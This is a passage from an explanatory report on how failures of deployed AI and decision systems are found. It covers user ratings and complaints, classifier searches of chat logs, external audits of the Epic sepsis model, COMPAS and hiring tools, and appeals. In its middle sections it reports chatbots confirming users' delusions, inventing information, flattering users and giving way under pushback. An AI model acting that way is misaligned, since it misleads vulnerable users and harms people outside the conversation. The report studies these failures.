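Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on answers with known errors. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a large AI model damage each one in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect. In one damaged answer, the instructions deleted every account in a database instead of only the inactive ones. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve each answer, once with simulated user feedback and once without. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints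 from public chat logs, excluding complaints about matters of taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions being vegan.

| Answers | Model making the repair | Problem fixed without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately damaged | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

On the damaged answers, the small model gained more than 30 percentage points from feedback. In a smaller test, even feedback that indicated only that something was wrong raised the large model's success rate to 89.7%. A thumbs-down alone can therefore help somewhat with repair, though much less than an explanation.

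The researchers then selected the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model choose the better answer or declare a tie. On real complaints, this judge chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. It could recognise such errors when nothing else differed, as it chose an original answer over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time. But when two answers also differed in style and layout, it often failed to choose the correct one.

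When the large model acted as judge, it chose correctly in 88% of cases involving errors it could fix without help, but in 72% of cases involving errors it could fix only with feedback. An operator who replaces user reports with an AI reviewer of similar ability is therefore likely to miss many of the errors that the chatbot misses.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it appears in the table. The test was whether the new answer did what the user had asked for, and only one of the two versions had access to that request. Human checkers also agreed poorly with the automatic verdicts on the real complaints (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the damaged answers). The damaged answers avoid these problems, but the feedback on them came from a model that knew exactly what the error was, so it was more reliable than feedback from real users.

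The two studies are easier to reconcile for detection than for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repaired single answers and did not train a model, so they have not shown that a better judge would improve Liu and colleagues' training results. An operator who only wants to find failures doesn't need that evidence, because complaints often identify real problems that an AI reviewer would overlook. But complaints don't reveal failures in answers that users like.

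### Conversations that users like too much

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to search for harm that users might not report. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user lets the AI make moral judgements or personal decisions for them.

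The study used a method from *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A small model first discarded irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and summarised what had happened in the worrying ones. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model wrote a description of each group. The researchers read only these descriptions and the percentages.

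The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. It appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some, Claude assured users over dozens of messages that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In about one in 300 conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which makes a bad answer more dangerous but is not itself a failure of the model.

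An operator could not have found these cases by spot checks, because 1,000 random conversations would contain, on average, fewer than one case of severe reality distortion. The risk also varied by topic. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

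The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing, and the severe rate depends on telling them apart. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice often don't return to the chat to say so.

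#### What the ratings showed

The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations where it was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

Ratings reflected some of the harm. Users gave ratings well below average when they showed signs, often regret, of having acted against their own values, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. A person who still believes a falsehood has no reason to complain about it, so the harm can continue without lowering the ratings.

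This finding agrees with the experiments in which people preferred a flattering chatbot, and it adds evidence from ordinary use. But it doesn't show that most users like such conversations. Sharma and colleagues caution that people choose whether to rate, so rated conversations may differ from the rest. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply.

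Self-selection also makes trends hard to interpret. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible reason is that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so users submit fewer complaints about them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates those 400 complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed.

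### Rare crises

Developers also use classifiers to look for emergencies that users are unlikely to report as product faults. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
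| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people. A person in a psychotic crisis who gets a reply that supports the delusion is unlikely to press thumbs down.

Very rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 100 of a million messages show real signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It then flags about 1,090 messages, of which only 8% are real cases, so counting the flagged messages would overstate the true number elevenfold. Experts could correct the figure by reviewing a sample of the flagged messages. To estimate how many cases the classifier missed, they would also have to review unflagged messages, of which only about one in 100,000 is a real case. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its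 estimates may change substantially.

These percentages count people who may be in trouble, so to count failures, someone also has to judge the replies. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it gave only the relative change for real traffic, so outsiders can't tell how many bad replies remained.

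### Which failures users report

Users are good at reporting failures that they notice, dislike and can check. A programmer knows within seconds that code doesn't run, and anyone can tell that a reply ignored a request for a one-word answer.

According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), an automatic classifier found that by mid-2025 ChatGPT users sent more than four satisfied follow-up messages for every dissatisfied one. The ratio was about seven to one in conversations about self-expression but only about two to one for technical help. ChatGPT may have been worse at technical questions, but the same pattern would appear even if the error rates were equal, because users can test a technical answer and have no comparable way to test a reply about their feelings. The classifier's results are also open to doubt, since Thoughtful Technologist's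 *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that human raters who judged user satisfaction in 149 conversations barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.13).

Users may not report failures that please them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A classifier found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A user who is told that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them gets the support they were probably hoping for and sees no obvious error to report.

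Objections from users can make flattery more likely. Claude flattered users in 18% of the conversations in which they pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Such a conversation may look like a success in the log because the model gave way and the user stopped complaining, so an operator who counted only unresolved complaints would miss the failure.

Plausible errors go unreported because users rarely notice them, so making the report button easier to find would help very little.

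Finally, the person harmed may not be the user. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's distortions of reality were most often about what another person thought or felt. In other conversations, it labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, and users reported ending relationships on that basis. The partner never sees the conversation and cannot rate it. This is similar to the position of a refused loan applicant, except that the applicant at least learns that someone made a decision. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chatbot interfaces, argues that companies should move away from adjusting answers to users' preferences and instead discuss the technology's purpose with the groups their models affect.

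### Privacy and the review of logs

Since users don't report these failures, someone has to look for them in the logs, which contain some of the most private things people write. Developers therefore use software to read conversations that their own researchers do not see. Microsoft's study of its workplace chatbot, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), used an "eyes-off" system that released only approved, aggregated figures. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of business use of ChatGPT, states that no researcher read individual customers' messages. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that Anthropic's tool also suppresses results that describe too few customers.

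These safeguards limit what people read, but not necessarily other uses of the chats. Six leading American developers feed users' conversations back into their models, some with no way to opt out, according to Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*.

Classifiers are also harder to check when researchers can't read the conversations. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups wrote questions, a model answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only categories and percentages. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can open the conversations to check. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, whose chats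 anyone can read. Some questions worked well there but gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use than WildChat does.

When developers read conversations, they may have to rely on ones that users chose to share. On Claude's website, pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends the conversation to Anthropic. In the study of personal guidance, staff manually checked the classifier only on conversations submitted this way. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations to measure their trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Because of privacy rules, researchers rely again on the self-selected sample that the classifiers were supposed to improve on.

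Another option is to ask users for consent in advance. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientists who work with AI agents, always keeps ratings and usage figures but stores a conversation's text only if the user opts in. Its designers expect ratings to show which kinds of action fail, and the text to help explain why. If few people opt in, or mainly enthusiasts do, the explanations will come from an unrepresentative group. Even in the genetics trial, where response rates were very high, some conversations had no feedback. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers did not read these conversations, so they could not tell whether the conversations fell outside the study or the participants had not submitted feedback.

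Most of this evidence comes from the companies that run the chatbots. In MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that no independent source can corroborate it. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven collections of chats that users agreed to share. Outsiders can check those conversations directly, but they can't tell how closely people who share their chats resemble everyone else. Anthropic's pilot gave three outside groups real traffic and the right to publish unwelcome findings, but the company chose the groups, ran the tool and reviewed the output for privacy and misuse before releasing it.

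## Audits of decision systems

A patient whom a risk model ranks too low leaves no record of reactions, as a chatbot user does, so someone has to look for the failure. An audit is a planned check of a system against a stated standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits by a company's own staff from external audits by regulators, researchers or hired firms. Internal auditors usually see more, but companies rarely publish the findings, so outsiders tend not to treat them as independent.

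Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, sort auditors by how much they can see. A company's own team can usually inspect the model and its training data. A trusted outside firm may get documents and supervised access. Journalists, academics and users can typically observe only what goes in and what comes out. Much can be done even at that last level, because the three main audit designs do not need the system's code:

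| Design | What the auditor compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit | Scores with what later happened to the same people | Scores and outcome records, usually from an institution that uses the system |
| Test cases | Outputs for inputs that the auditor prepared | A way to submit inputs |
| Records audit | Past scores or decisions for different groups of people | Files from a public-records request, a court or a cooperative operator |

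### Comparing scores with later outcomes

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients for this care if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (4.8 on average, against 3.8).

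The score predicted the cost of each patient's care, which the designers used as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model therefore ranked them as healthier than they were. When the researchers simulated a selection that closed the gap in illness, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

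The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked it only against cost would have found no fault. The researchers found the fault because they also had diagnoses and test results, which let them compare how ill patients with the same score were. Those records contain only illnesses that doctors had found, so if doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap was wider. The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got a similar result. Predicting a mixture of cost and health instead reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

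#### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that mortality rises 4% for each hour that treatment is late. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

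*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluates Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The researchers didn't need Epic's help because their hospital was a customer and held both the model's scores and the patients' outcomes. The AUC was 0.63, substantially below what Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert setting, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%).

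Those figures imply that about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Most of those with sepsis were already getting antibiotics in time. Only 183 were not, so the alert might have helped roughly one in 38 of the patients it flagged.

Epic and the auditors used different definitions of sepsis as ground truth. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

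A later audit at the same hospital changed the timing instead. Doctors often suspect sepsis and start treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria, and the Epic model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Its score could therefore rise because a doctor had already noticed the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy three times:

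| Scores included | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Every row covers the same model at the same hospital. The last row is closest to what a doctor would want from an early warning, and there the model's ranking was no better than chance.

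Part of the drop occurred because less information is available early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on file when treatment began and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate this cause from the model's reliance on clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored those orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction is therefore hard for any model, but Epic's also seems to have relied on clinicians' orders. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found similarly poor performance in two county emergency departments in Texas. Across 145,885 visits in 2023, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

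These results describe the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second, a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records, and it is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one scored the same patients in the background. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. On scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

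Most of the model's alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied a neighbour's setting could get a very different number of alerts. The results also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

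An audit's results also depend on whether it counts patients or individual scores. In Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about 2% of individual high scores preceded sepsis within four hours. The first figure is useful to a hospital that wants a watch list, while the second helps a nurse decide whether to interrupt her work. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises earlier audits for not reporting both. It found an AUC of 0.86 over 31,951 stays, with about six false alerts for each true one.

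Errors in the recorded outcomes also distort outcome audits. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the doctors missed appears in the data as a patient without sepsis. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would help the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly since the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The problem is greater for lenders and employers because rejected applicants have no outcome to record (the selective labels problem).

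A bad system can stay in use after an audit of it is published. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### Sending in test cases

An auditor who has no records can create cases instead. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which gave them plenty of dark-skinned and light-skinned faces of both sexes, and submitted them all. The error rates were:

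| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The audit found the problem mainly because of the photographs it used. If darker-skinned women had made up 5% of the set, Microsoft's errors on them would have added about one percentage point to its overall error rate, too little for anyone to notice.

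The Gender Shades results no longer describe those products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, and found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Public embarrassment apparently led the companies named in the first audit to improve their products, but had much less effect on their competitors.

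A job application usually has no right answer, so auditors of hiring systems use matched cases, which are identical except for one detail such as the name. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five widely used language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that suggested a gender and race. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than white men. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of selection by one to three percentage points.

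The sample had to be enormous to detect effects of that size. If half of all applicants normally pass a screening, an auditor needs about 7,700 applications from each of two groups to detect a gap of two percentage points between them, with the same 5% and 20% error allowances as in the earlier calculation of 800 cases. Using pairs of otherwise identical résumés can reduce this number because it removes much of the variation between applicants. An auditor can put 7,700 résumés from each group through a language model in an afternoon. Sending them to a real employer would overwhelm its recruiters, would probably break the website's terms of use, and would reveal only the final decision, after other software and people had also influenced it.

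The models were easy to test, but the study does not show what happens at any particular company, because an employer may give the model different instructions, set a different cut-off or hide the names. The five models are also now out of date.

Matched cases avoid the missing-outcome problem. The auditor doesn't need to know whether either applicant would have done the job well, because two people with the same résumé should get the same answer. For the same reason, the method can't detect a tool that wrongly rejects both of them.

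### Analysing records from outside

Some institutions have to release their records. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, used a public-records request to obtain risk scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The scores came from COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) matched the scores of more than 7,000 people with their later criminal records, without seeing the formula behind the scores.

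ProPublica reported that the program was biased against Black defendants, because those who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a medium or high risk score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of the Black and white defendants with such scores went on to reoffend. ProPublica's own tables support both statements:

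| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The second row contains ProPublica's complaint and the last row Northpointe's defence. An example with round numbers shows that both can be right. Suppose a system has the same precision and miss rate for two groups of 1,000 people. Its precision is 60%, meaning that 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and its miss rate is 40%, meaning that it fails to flag 40% of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend, which is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

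| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged, at 60% precision | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Nothing in the table depends on how the system works inside. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule, in which *p* is the share of people who reoffend:

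false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and miss rates are equal across groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. Equalizing the false positive rates therefore means giving up equal precision or equal miss rates. For example, to lower group A's false positive rate to 17% with the same precision, the system could flag only about 215 people in that group, of whom 129 would reoffend. It would then miss 74% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's.

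The two measures matter to different people. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how often such flags are right. An auditor can't use statistics to decide whose concern should take priority. Vadlamani and colleagues show that a later auditing tool, AVOIR, confirms ProPublica's claim under one definition of fairness and Northpointe's under the other. They conclude that an audit needs a clear specification before anyone interprets the data.

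Both sides also measured reoffending by rearrest, which is a doubtful measure because a rearrest is not the same as a crime. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate of reoffending will be too high, which would distort every row of ProPublica's table.

#### The Dutch student-grant agency

Race appears in American arrest records, but many European agencies, including DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, hold no such data about the people they assess. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to choose whose address to check, sometimes with a home visit. The profile used the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents', but not ethnicity or nationality.

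Journalists reported in 2023 that the checks seemed to fall mainly on students with a migration background, and an external investigation by the firm PwC later confirmed the disparity. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, which means that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. The rule gave higher risk scores to vocational students and to students who lived close to their parents, and students with a non-European background were more likely than others to be in each of these groups.

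*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a further audit, conducted with DUO, of more than 250,000 students. The audit tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. The software sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for clusters with unusually high risk scores. Human experts then have to work out who is in those clusters and whether the difference is justified. In this audit, the clusters pointed to the known disparity.

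Such a search will also turn up differences due to chance, just as testing 50 inputs for drift produces false alarms. The researchers used simulations to show how the tool can mislead, and they treat its output as a reason for people to investigate rather than a finding of discrimination. A pattern is also easier to recognise when one already knows it is there, so it is unclear whether an auditor with the same clusters in 2013 would have understood what they meant.

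### New York City's compulsory audits

No law required these audits. New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

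The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if it publishes a ratio of 0.3.

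An impact ratio does not show whether anyone was rejected by mistake. For example, a tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group.

#### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students examined 391 employers five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but the researchers explain that nobody can know how many of these were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may use the tool too lightly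 to fall under it, or may have no tool. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The researchers calculate that the fine for ignoring the law is at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit that shows a large disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

#### What the audits contained

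Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city keeps no central collection. By November 2024, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. These findings are consistent because each audit contains ratios for many groups and counts toward the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

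Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several, most had not. Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the example above without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit with enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption behind this figure is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

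Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The rules allow invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results reflected that function rather than the hiring tool. The rules also allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. For example, nine of ten equal-sized employers might advance half of the men and half of the women, while the tenth sets its cut-off so that half of the men but only a quarter of the women advance. The tenth employer's ratio of women's to men's rates would be 0.5, but all ten could post the pooled ratio of 0.95.

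Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute such problems to rules that let each auditor decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

#### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task, and had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

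In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and called its enforcement ineffective. The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The 17 potential problems are unconfirmed, but even if half were not violations, the department would have missed most of the rest. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

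Better call routing will have only a limited effect. The city's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, but a rejected applicant who never received a notice has no way of knowing that a tool was used. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) make a similar point to employers, that non-compliance often comes to light only through structured reviews.

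New York's law put figures on the public record that outsiders would not otherwise have seen, and it gave researchers enough material to show how weak the audits were. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes it impossible to find out whether it has reduced discrimination. I don't think this proves that compulsory audits can't work, since New York let employers judge for themselves what was in scope, set no minimum standard and carried out hardly any inspections. Some states have taken different approaches. Illinois has prohibited AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026. Connecticut will require employers to disclose their tools from October 2027, but it will not require a bias audit.

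### What audits miss

An audit covers only the period its data come from. If a tool gets worse at a random time between two annual audits, the next audit is on average six months away, and its figures may combine a few bad months with many good ones. In New York, some employers' 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as their 2023 reports. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor deployed systems continuously and to state how uncertain each result is. Continuous monitoring requires a steady supply of data, which outside auditors rarely have.

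The chosen measure also limits what an audit can find. Local Law 144 covers only race and sex, so an employer whose tool rejects older or disabled applicants can pass every year. An audit of the health-risk score that compared predicted with actual costs would have missed the bias. Auditors can reduce this risk by using several measures, but the measures may disagree, as they did for COMPAS.

Finally, a system is audited only if someone thinks to examine it. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, whereas an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to handle job applications. Governments may not have a full list of their own systems. A further state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its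 latest annual list contained a record number of tools. But an agency can only report what it recognises as an algorithm, and it might overlook something as simple as DUO's risk profile, which was a short set of rules about a student's course, age and address.

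## Complaints, appeals and incident reports

Complaints, appeals and incident reports come from people or companies that already suspect something went wrong, so they can expose failures in systems that no auditor has chosen to examine. But what these records can prove depends on who files them and who doesn't.

### What a person must know before complaining

A person harmed by an automated decision needs to know that a decision was made about her, that it may be wrong, and where to complain. She also needs to know that AI was involved, because otherwise her complaint may not be recorded as an AI failure. If each of these four requirements rules out half of the remaining people, one in 16 files a useful complaint.

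Many people can't complain about a decision system because they don't know it was used on them. The patients whom the health-risk score ranked too low for extra care had no reason to know that a ranking existed, and a New York job applicant who got no notice could not know that software had screened her.

A wrong fact is easier to recognise than a wrong prediction. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, includes the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient. An AI note-taking tool reportedly wrote in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. She knew this was false because it was about her own life. A refused loan applicant has no such way to check the prediction behind the refusal.

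Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that people can contest a decision only if they have enough information to demand that the institution revoke it. Explanations are supposed to help people contest decisions. A popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher". Huang and Grote conclude that such explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

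Suppose the lender's file wrongly lists a missed payment. The explanation about income may still be true, because a higher income would have outweighed the missed payment. But it draws the applicant's attention to her salary, and she never learns about the false entry. She may spend a year trying to earn more when she could have had the refusal reversed. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. If she thought to ask, this applicant could then find out what would have happened with no missed payments.

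### What appeals can prove

An appeal produces a second judgement on a refusal. It works best when the question can be answered from existing records, such as when a reviewer uses medical records to decide whether a treatment met an insurer's rules.

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for many expensive treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but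 the figures do not separate refusals that involved AI from those that did not.

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all refusals were wrong. An example with round numbers shows why the figures don't prove this:

| Outcome of the refusal | Refusals | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 80 | 80 |
| Appealed and upheld | 20 | 0 |
| Never appealed | 900 | 0 to 900 |
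| Total | 1,000 | 80 to 980 |

Even if every appeal were decided correctly, between 8% and 98% of refusals could be wrongful. With the actual Medicare Advantage figures, the range is about 9% to 98%.

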